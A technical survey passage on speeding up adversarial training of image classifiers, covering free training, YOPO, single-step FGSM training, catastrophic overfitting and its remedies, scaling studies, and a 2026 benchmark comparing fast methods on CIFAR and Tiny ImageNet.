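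The attack is weaker than m steps of PGD. When a new batch arrives, δ still comes from other images, so it is little better than noise for the new ones. With m = 4, the four weight updates use images that have had zero, one, two and three attack steps, or 1.5 on average. Each step also has the full size ε, so each entry of δ can only be −ε, 0 or ε. Each change to δ is computed with the weights from before the latest update, as in the parallel method of Liu and colleagues.

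The results on CIFAR-10 were nevertheless as good as those of seven-step PGD, in about a seventh of the time. The limit was 8 levels, and the researchers tested with 20-step PGD:

| Training | Unchanged images | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
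| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 was more accurate than seven-step PGD training, by about three percentage points under attack and two on unchanged images.

On ImageNet, each free training run of a ResNet-50 took under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 processors. These are the accuracies with an L∞ limit of 2 levels, under a 100-step attack:

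| Training | Unchanged images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

Two days of training on four processors gave robust accuracy of 40% or slightly more, but only against very small changes to the images. Repeating each batch more than four times made the model worse on both measures, because the stronger attack did not make up for the model returning to each image fewer times.

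At a limit of 4 levels, free training with m = 4 reached 31.8% in 3,016 minutes, while two-step PGD reached 36.3% in 10,435 minutes, about 3.5 times as long. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% but took about 2.4 times as long as with ResNet-50. For nearly equal robustness, free training was therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as two-step PGD. The larger network also needs more computation each time it is used.

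### Reusing work between attack steps

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", is a 2019 method by Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues that saves computation inside the attack. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product of two parts:

∇ₓL = (derivative of the first layer's output with respect to the input)ᵀ · p

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, while the other part needs only the first layer. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for several attack steps that recompute only the first layer, then runs another full pass to refresh it. YOPO-5-3 does this five times with three steps each, so an image gets 15 attack steps for five full gradient evaluations and some extra first-layer computation. Fifteen-step PGD training needs 16 full evaluations.

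*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes YOPO as an optimal-control formulation in which the layers are successive moments in time and the attacker can act only at the first. YOPO approximates everything after the first layer as linear while p is fixed. The three steps must therefore be small enough that the later layers respond in much the same way throughout.

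Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with YOPO-5-3 on CIFAR-10, using the same wide network and batch size as the YOPO study. Against a 20-step PGD attack, free training with m = 10 reached 48.03% accuracy and YOPO reached 47.98%.

In 2025, Hou and colleagues extended the idea of reuse to every layer. They measured how much each layer's values change from one attack step to the next in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The changes shrank quickly after the first few steps, at different rates in different layers, and were smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. Their attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a set fraction, and otherwise reuses the earlier output. Reused outputs would normally block the gradient from reaching the input, so the method supplies a substitute gradient at those points. In adversarial training, it gave comparable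 results with 30% of the original computation.

### Attacking a quarter of each batch

All these methods attack every image. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only 25% of each batch with ten-step PGD and leave the other images unchanged. The training loss combines the loss on the attacked images with the ordinary loss on the whole batch.

They tried two ways of choosing the images. The first favours images with a margin close to zero, where the margin is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. These images are near the decision boundary, so they should be the most useful for learning where to put it. The second favours images whose weight gradient points in nearly the same direction as the batch average. For the first two epochs, images are chosen at random because an untrained network's margins are not very informative.

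| CIFAR-10 training | Unchanged images | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| PGD on every image | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| PGD on a random 25% | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| PGD on 25%, chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| PGD on 25%, chosen by gradient | 73.5% | 32.2% |

Choosing examples by margin worked much better than choosing them at random, and slightly better than attacking all of them. But the baseline is weak. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD eight years earlier, though with a wider network. The ordinary network's 11.6% is also surprisingly high, since such networks usually fall to nearly zero under PGD of this size. Either the test attack was weak or the set-up was unusual. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack as one of their tests but give no results for it.

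Their selective training took 198.53 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 255.62 minutes for PGD on every image. They call this a reduction of nearly two times, but the ratio is 1.29. The expected ratio based on gradient evaluations is 2.9, because selective training averages 3.75 per image (one for the ordinary loss, plus another 11 for a quarter of the images) and full PGD training needs 11. Part of the difference may come from the hardware, because a graphics processor can take almost as long to process a quarter of a small batch as the whole batch.

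### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim's method, from August 2026, uses no attack. It applies to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. At each hidden layer, the method subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it, and passes the difference through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. The result is a vector of label scores that shows how the layer's ReLUs affect the output. Training multiplies this vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's scores, and penalises the network if its prediction changes. This needs only extra forward computation and the usual backward pass for the weights.

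The corresponding directions in the input seem to matter to an attacker. AutoAttack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 28.0% of images when the L2 length of the change was at most 10% of the image's own length. The input had 784 dimensions, and removing just seven of these directions from the changes cut the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions left it at 25.4%.

An epoch took 12.7 seconds. PGD training took 5.4 seconds plus 2.65 seconds for each attack step, so the new method costs as much as about 2.8 steps, and 40-step training takes 8.7 times as long. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

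| L2 limit, relative to the image | Ordinary | No input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at small budgets, but an ordinary network does almost as well there, so there is little robustness to gain. At larger budgets, three-step PGD takes about the same time as their method and gives clearly better results. Their method describes the network's behaviour only near the original image, which explains why it works less well as the changes to the image grow.

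It might also save less on larger networks, because the extra forward work increases with the number of layers. Johnson and Rim outline a way to share this work between layers, but their timings do not yet include this method. They tested only on MNIST and make no claims about larger images.

### A billion images

Developers who wanted to train on much larger datasets have instead kept PGD and reduced the computation needed for most of the training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits training into a long, light stage and a short, intensive one. In the standard version, the first stage uses one attack step on images reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, and the second uses three steps on images of 224 × 224 pixels.

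Both savings reduced robustness only slightly in tests on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and processes them together. Halving the image's height and width leaves a quarter of the patches. With the second stage included, this lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the short second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

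Web images come with captions instead of ImageNet labels, so the researchers used a text encoder from an existing CLIP-type model, which matches images with descriptions. They kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained the image network to match each image with its caption after an attack that tries to break the match.

The table shows the results of increasing model size, dataset size and training length. Image counts include repeats, and the two step counts are for the first and second stages. Computation is in units of 10¹⁹ operations. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million images, LAION-400M has 400 million, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion.

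| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen | Attack steps | Computation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 0.29 billion | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 0.29 billion | 1, 3 | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.29 billion | 1, 3 | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 0.83 billion | 1, 3 | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 1, 3 | 8.8 | 62.2% |
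| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 2, 3 | 38.6 | 68.2% |

Between the second and third rows, which used the same model, training length and computation, more varied data added 1.4 percentage points. The extra data helped larger models more. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K.

The largest model, ViT-g/14, has a billion weights and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4 levels. The previous best model, a Swin-L trained with three attack steps on 384 million full-size images, counting repeats, reached 59.6%. Training ViT-g/14 took 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 12 times as many as the Swin-L. It also reached 70.4% accuracy against attacks with an L2 limit of 2, a type not used in its training.

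Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Counting patches and passes gives a factor of about nine, because most of the training used images of 84 × 84 pixels, which have 36 patches instead of 256, and two attack steps instead of three. Even by this lower estimate, training without these savings would have needed roughly 100 times the computation of the previous best model.

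Two studies from 2025 suggest that adding data is not always so effective. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on ImageNet with computer-generated images. They found that the loss began to oscillate and the model then overfitted to the adversarial examples, and they propose ways to reduce the problem. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares existing models under gradient-free attacks, image corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. These tests are much milder than PGD, but the results also support enlarging the model, not only the dataset.

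### Scaling laws for robustness

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% with Mądry and colleagues' model to 71% in 2023, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Much of the computing power behind the best models came from large industrial labs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take this. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images made by generative models, with ten PGD steps and a limit of 8 levels. Then they fitted a formula to the loss:

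loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset. In the main version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The factor is larger because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image, and because the attack steps add computation. For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the best balance between model size and dataset size. With good generated images, both should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for a model and a dataset each about three times as large.

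By this standard, the previous best model, which had 267 million weights and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its dataset. A network of 79 million weights reached 71.6% with the same training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples and reached 73.7%. Their best training runs took more than 10²¹ operations, the same order of magnitude as training the billion-weight ImageNet model, even though the images were only 32 × 32 pixels.

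The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation developers use. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. They were right much less often than on the unchanged versions of those images. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the object was no longer recognisable or the image now clearly showed something else. A person who recognised every image the model got right, and did as well as the three on the rest, would score about 90.5%. This is close to the predicted limit, but three researchers from the same team are a small sample. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy to 79.5%.

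The team estimates that reaching the human score would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited real training images. That would take 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024 around 3,000 years. Each training step with ten-step PGD takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so even an attack that required no computation would only shorten this to about 300 years.

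## Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Training with a single attack step takes two gradient evaluations per image, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. For several years most researchers thought the reduction in computation wasn't worthwhile, because the resulting models resisted almost no attacks other than single-step ones.

### Early failures on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used 50 machines to train Inception v3 on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples. They used a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They attacked half of each batch and drew the size of each change at random, up to 16 pixel levels, because a network trained at one fixed size was robust only to changes of that size.

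At 8 levels, this training raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by less than a percentage point. But when the researchers split the attack into ten steps of one level each, accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 1.8%. They also tried training on multi-step examples and saw no benefit.

They avoided plain FGSM because of an effect they named label leaking. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 88.7% of images that FGSM had changed by 8 levels, but only 76.6% of unchanged images. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so its changes depend on that label, and a single step is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise them. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took several steps.

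Avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training on single-step examples can lower the loss by making the model robust, so that no change within the budget does much damage. It can also lower the loss through gradient masking, where the loss becomes so curved around each image that the single-step attack is weak.

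Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in the Inception v3 model from the 2016 study. The single step reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients had become longer, so the loss had not simply flattened out.

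Attacks made for other networks confirmed this. At 16 levels, the adversarially trained model misclassified 26.6% of the examples computed against itself, but 36.3% of those computed against an ordinary Inception v4. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also trained on examples made against other, fixed networks, since training the model cannot weaken an attack that uses another network's gradients. This protected the model against attackers who don't have its weights, which is easier than making it resist direct attacks.

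### A random start and a short schedule

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, made single-step training work with a small alteration. Their attack starts from a random point η within the budget, takes one step of size α from there, and clips the result:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

The idea came from free adversarial training, which starts each attack from the change left over from the previous batch. Wong and colleagues suspected that any start other than zero would do. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs with a limit of 8 levels and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

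| Starting change | Step size | Unchanged images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8 levels | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Earlier single-step models had looked robust only because the tests were weak, so the researchers also used formal verification to compute the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks. At a limit of 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The calculation was too slow for larger limits or networks.

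Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with over 10 hours for the free method. Most of that saving came not from the attack but from two techniques used in DAWNBench, a competition for fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls to zero within a few epochs, and 16-bit arithmetic for much of the computation. They then applied both techniques to the other methods. The table shows what each method needed to reach 45%. The last column multiplies the number of epochs by the evaluations per image and the 50,000 training images.

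| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original set-up | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 | 82 million |
| Free, original set-up | 205 | 198 | 674 | 10 million |
| Seven-step PGD, fast set-up | 10 | 105 | 17.5 | 4 million |
| Free, fast set-up | 80 | 13 | 17.4 | 4 million |
| Single step, fast set-up | 15 | 25 | 6.3 | 1.5 million |

The fast set-up cut PGD training time by a factor of 284. Running fewer epochs gave a factor of about 20, and a smaller network and 16-bit arithmetic made each epoch about 14 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step cut the time by a further factor of 2.8.

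PGD training also produced a more robust model when it ran for longer. With the fast set-up and 40 epochs, it reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for the best single-step model in the first table.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used single-step training on a ResNet-50 for 15 epochs on four consumer graphics cards, starting with smaller images. With perturbations limited to 2 levels per pixel, the model reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while the free method took 52 hours on the same machine to reach 43.3%. The single-step model was less accurate on unchanged images, at 60.9% against 64.4%. With a limit of 4 levels, robust accuracy was 30.2% for the single-step model and 31.1% for the free method.

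The schedule matters here too. The single-step run used about 38 million gradient evaluations, and the free run used about 118 million. 16-bit arithmetic alone would have cut the free run to 39 hours. With the short schedule and the same number of evaluations as the single-step run, the free method reached only 27.8% at 4 levels. The single-step method therefore made better use of a small amount of computation, although nobody had tuned the short schedule for the free method.

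### The collapse in a training log

The two zeros in Wong and colleagues' first table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, the name they gave to the sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8 levels. It happened around epoch 23:

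| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients at nearby points | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A developer who logs only the training loss would think the model had suddenly improved. Comparing the FGSM and PGD losses would have given little warning either, since their ratio never exceeded 1.05 before the collapse.

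Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. In another run, with weights saved every 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. A warning sign appeared over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, when the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

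A multi-step test can miss the collapse if it is too weak. Pan's collapsed model had 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2 levels. Wong and colleagues tested for collapse by running five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This test takes very little computation. In the run with a zero start, stopping early preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, but accuracy on unchanged images was only 71.1%, 14 points below the full run.

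### How a full step can miss the damage

A one-dimensional example shows how a model can pass the single-step test and fail the multi-step one. Suppose that the budget is 1 and that the loss along the attack's direction changes by

δ − δ²

At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM takes the full step in the positive direction to δ = 1, where the loss is the same as at the start. At the midpoint, δ = 0.5, the loss is higher by 0.25. An attack with steps of 0.25 reaches the midpoint in two steps and stops there, because the slope is zero.

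Training on the FGSM example lowers the loss at δ = 1, where there is little to correct, and has no direct effect on the bump between δ = 0 and δ = 1. The bump can even grow. If the change in loss became 10 × (δ − δ²), the loss would rise by 2.5 at the midpoint and still not rise at the full step. A shorter FGSM step would partly solve the problem. In the original example, a step of 0.875 raises the loss by 0.11, so training could lower the loss there.

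Real networks start out with much straighter loss functions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a cosine similarity of 0.85 between nearby gradients in an untrained ResNet-18, which explains why single-step training works at first. They also showed that even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed at 10 levels, after one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

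### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. From a zero start, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the model never trains on anything in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether variety in the training examples is necessary by training with ten-step PGD and setting every value of the perturbation to +ε or −ε. These examples had no more variety than FGSM's, but the model reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training and 0% for FGSM. Variety is therefore not necessary if the attack finds a damaging combination of signs.

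They offered a different explanation, which is that clipping after a random start makes the change shorter on average. For an image with d input values, the average L2 length is at most

√d · √( α²/2 + ε²/3 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the formula gives a length of 7.1 · √d, compared with 8 · √d for plain FGSM. A gradient predicts the loss better over shorter distances, so the shorter single step is more accurate. With α = 16, the formula gives 8 · √d again, and Wong and colleagues' training collapsed at that step size.

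If the perturbation's length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels should work as well as FGSM with a random start. When the researchers stopped each run before any collapse, the two reached 45.4% and 45.6% robust accuracy, respectively. Plain FGSM with the full 8 levels reached 36.4%.

With the random start, training still collapses, but at a larger perturbation budget. In these experiments, plain FGSM worked up to 6 levels, while FGSM with the random start worked up to 9 and had zero robust accuracy at 10. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at still larger budgets.

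### Three remedies and their costs

Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *SORA* (2026) lists several kinds, including step sizes that vary by image and starting points taken from earlier attacks. GradAlign, N-FGSM and LIET work in quite different ways.

**GradAlign**, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises curvature directly. It adds this term to the training loss, where η is a random change within the budget:

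1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) )

The term is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the one-dimensional example, the slopes at 0 and 0.8 have opposite signs, so the penalty would be at its maximum. Reducing the penalty requires computing how the input gradient changes with the weights, which means differentiating through a backward pass. Training with the penalty took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, roughly the same as with five-step PGD. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every size up to 16 levels in 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, and up to 12 levels in 15-epoch runs on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Further CIFAR-10 runs at 24 and 32 levels did not collapse either.

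**N-FGSM**, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), treats noise as a way to vary the training data, not as part of the attack. It adds random noise from a range that can be wider than the budget, then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image without clipping the total change to the budget. If the noise reaches 16 levels and the step is 8, a pixel value can move by up to 24 levels under a nominal limit of 8. N-FGSM needs no more gradient evaluations than FGSM with a random start.

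*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) connects this approach with GradAlign. Adding noise made the gradients at nearby points more similar, while common ways of varying images (CutMix, Cutout and Mixup) did not. N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its changes can be longer than FGSM's, so keeping changes short is one way to avoid the collapse but not a requirement.

**LIET**, short for Label Information Elimination Training, returns to the idea behind label leaking. Chao Pan and three colleagues presented it in 2025 in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. The method tries to keep the correct label from showing in the pattern of the change:

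1. For each label, compute an FGSM change on a plain grey image. With no object in the image, the pattern mainly reflects the label.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern of its correct label, choosing at random.
3. Compute the attack's gradient at that point and make the adversarial example.
4. Train on the example, with a penalty if the model's predictions for the original and the changed image differ. The target labels are also softened, so that the correct label gets less than 100% of the probability.

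The grey-image patterns add almost nothing to the computation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten labels and the method refreshes the patterns every ten batches.

The LIET team compared the remedies at a limit of 16 levels, twice the usual one. The table gives averages over three 100-epoch runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the training time on one V100 graphics processor.

| Training | Minutes | Unchanged images | Under AutoAttack |
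|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 74 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74 | 63.1% | 22.5% |
| LIET | 101 | 52.7% | 25.2% |
| GradAlign | 229 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Ten-step PGD, averaged weights | 358 | 71.1% | 25.1% |

LIET matched PGD's robustness in less than a third of the time, but was 18 points less accurate on unchanged images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of accuracy loss as a general problem that gets worse as the budget grows.

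GradAlign's accuracy on unchanged images had a standard deviation of 26 points across the three runs, so at least one of them probably failed. This conflicts with the earlier result at 16 levels. The longer schedule may explain the difference, or the penalty may need a different weight with that schedule.

Network size also matters. On the much larger WideResNet-28-10, the random start collapsed even at 8 levels, while all three remedies avoided collapse. At 16 levels, N-FGSM and LIET still avoided it, reaching 21.7% and 23.8%, but GradAlign fell to 3.0%. The team trained this network only once with each method. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, N-FGSM and LIET both reached about 11% at 12 levels, compared with 12% for PGD.

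Single-step training on ImageNet may not need a remedy at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2 or 4 levels, even with plain FGSM. At 6 levels, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, which is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs with other random seeds, so this result may have been due to chance.

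### Sparse attacks

All of these remedies assume that the attacker may change every pixel a little. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studied single-step training on CIFAR-10 against sparse attacks limited to 20 pixels. Training with 20 attack steps gave 36.2% accuracy under a strong set of sparse attacks, while training with one step gave zero.

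Here the collapse happens because the single step chooses the wrong pixels, not because it is too large. If the full step were overshooting, as in the one-dimensional example, a scaled-down version of the same change should fool the model. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a collapsed model with 77.5% accuracy on unchanged images. Accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any scale they tested, and it rose to 90.4% at full size, yet stronger sparse attacks fooled the model on every image. Adjusting the step's size can't correct the choice of pixels, so GradAlign and adaptive step sizes were ineffective or insufficient.

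Letting the attack change more pixels during training somewhat improved its choice of pixels, but training became unstable. With 120 pixels, accuracy on unchanged images fell to 32.5%.

Zhong and colleagues traced the instability to how the loss depends on the weights. Suppose the worst change to an image is δ₁ under one set of weights and δ₂ under a slightly different set. Their bound on the difference between the two weight gradients includes a term that grows with the distance between δ₁ and δ₂. Under an L∞ limit of 8 levels, δ₁ and δ₂ can differ by at most 16 levels at any pixel value. In a sparse attack, each chosen pixel can change by the full range, and a tiny weight update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, so the gradient can jump at almost every update.

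They therefore smoothed the loss with softened labels and a two-part loss like that of TRADES. The TRADES-type loss alone raised one-step training from zero to 31.0%, compared with 61.7% for 20 steps with the same loss. They report that using both measures eliminated the collapse and made the gap to multi-step training much smaller.

### Competing explanations

Researchers agree that the training attack no longer does damage after a collapse, but they disagree about why the collapse happens. Many now favour a version of label leaking. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the attack's change to an image comes to contain the label, and that this information eventually dominates the model's predictions. To test this, the researchers gave each image a random label, computed an FGSM change for that label, and checked whether the network predicted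 it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the change to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a model give a certain label whatever else the image shows.

Label information explains how accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unchanged images, but two results suggest that it is not the only cause of the collapse. First, the 2016 ImageNet network trained on an attack that never used the correct label, and it showed no label leaking. It still had almost no robustness to multi-step attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues found strong curvature in it. Second, the LIET team found that adding a pattern from a grey image made the collapsed model predict the pattern's label for about 44% of images at an attack size of 16 levels, but for only 10.5% at 8 levels, which is about chance with ten labels. Models collapse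 at 8 levels too. Label patterns that work only on the image they came from could still play a part.

Curvature can also make an attacked image easier to classify, as a pattern that reveals the label does, so the two explanations are not strict alternatives. If the loss in the one-dimensional example changed by δ − 2δ², the full step would lower it by 1, although a quarter of the step would raise it.

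*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the model collapses because it forgets features that several classes share. The study's measure of these features fell sharply after a collapse. However, the study compares the model at epoch 10, at its best checkpoint and after the collapse, so the forgetting could equally be a result of the collapse.

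In a November 2026 study, Pan examined the weights instead of the input. He kept a running average of the weights over roughly the last 2,000 batches. When plain FGSM training collapsed, the averaged model kept its robust accuracy of 44% to 46%. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its original value. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to steer the optimiser back towards the robust weights.

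This suggests repairing a collapse by resetting the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on a validation set drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined the reset with a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs at 8 levels. With the reset, all four runs stayed robust. Resetting one of them at a fixed epoch, without detecting a collapse, worked nearly as well, so the benefit comes from the averaged weights. Training took about an hour, compared with two for PGD.

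Pan's explanation of the drift is incomplete. He describes it as random movement in directions that barely affect the training loss, and averaging largely cancels random movements. But he also concludes that under plain FGSM the drift has a steady direction, which eventually drags the average along. The reset could not keep plain FGSM runs competitive. Something other than random movement must supply the steady direction, and growing curvature and label information are both possible sources. The reset also works only if the collapse shows up on the validation images. In one run without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed at 59% on those images while it fell to 26% on the test set.

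## Twenty fast methods compared under equal conditions, 2026

Published robustness scores for fast adversarial training depend heavily on experimental details. In *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Pan, Li and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.1% at the best point in training and 0% at the end, so two studies of the same method could report opposite results if they evaluated different checkpoints.

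Chao Pan and Xin Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to compare fast methods under equal conditions. They point out that the models on public leaderboards differ in network design, training length, optimiser and data, and that some of the best were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. A high score may therefore come from a larger network or more data rather than a better way of making adversarial examples.

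Pan and Yao rewrote 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a closely related PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. Every run lasted 100 epochs, with the same optimiser and batch size, no extra data and a limit of 8 levels. They ran each method with three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the images. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on a small validation set, then tested it with AutoAttack.

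### Accuracy and training time

The table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack, its standard deviation across the three runs (in percentage points), and the training time (in seconds). "Averaged" means the final model uses a running average of the weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 28,573 |
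| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 17.04% ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 18.74% ± 0.11 | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
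| Free | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 13.51% ± 0.12 | 8,293 |
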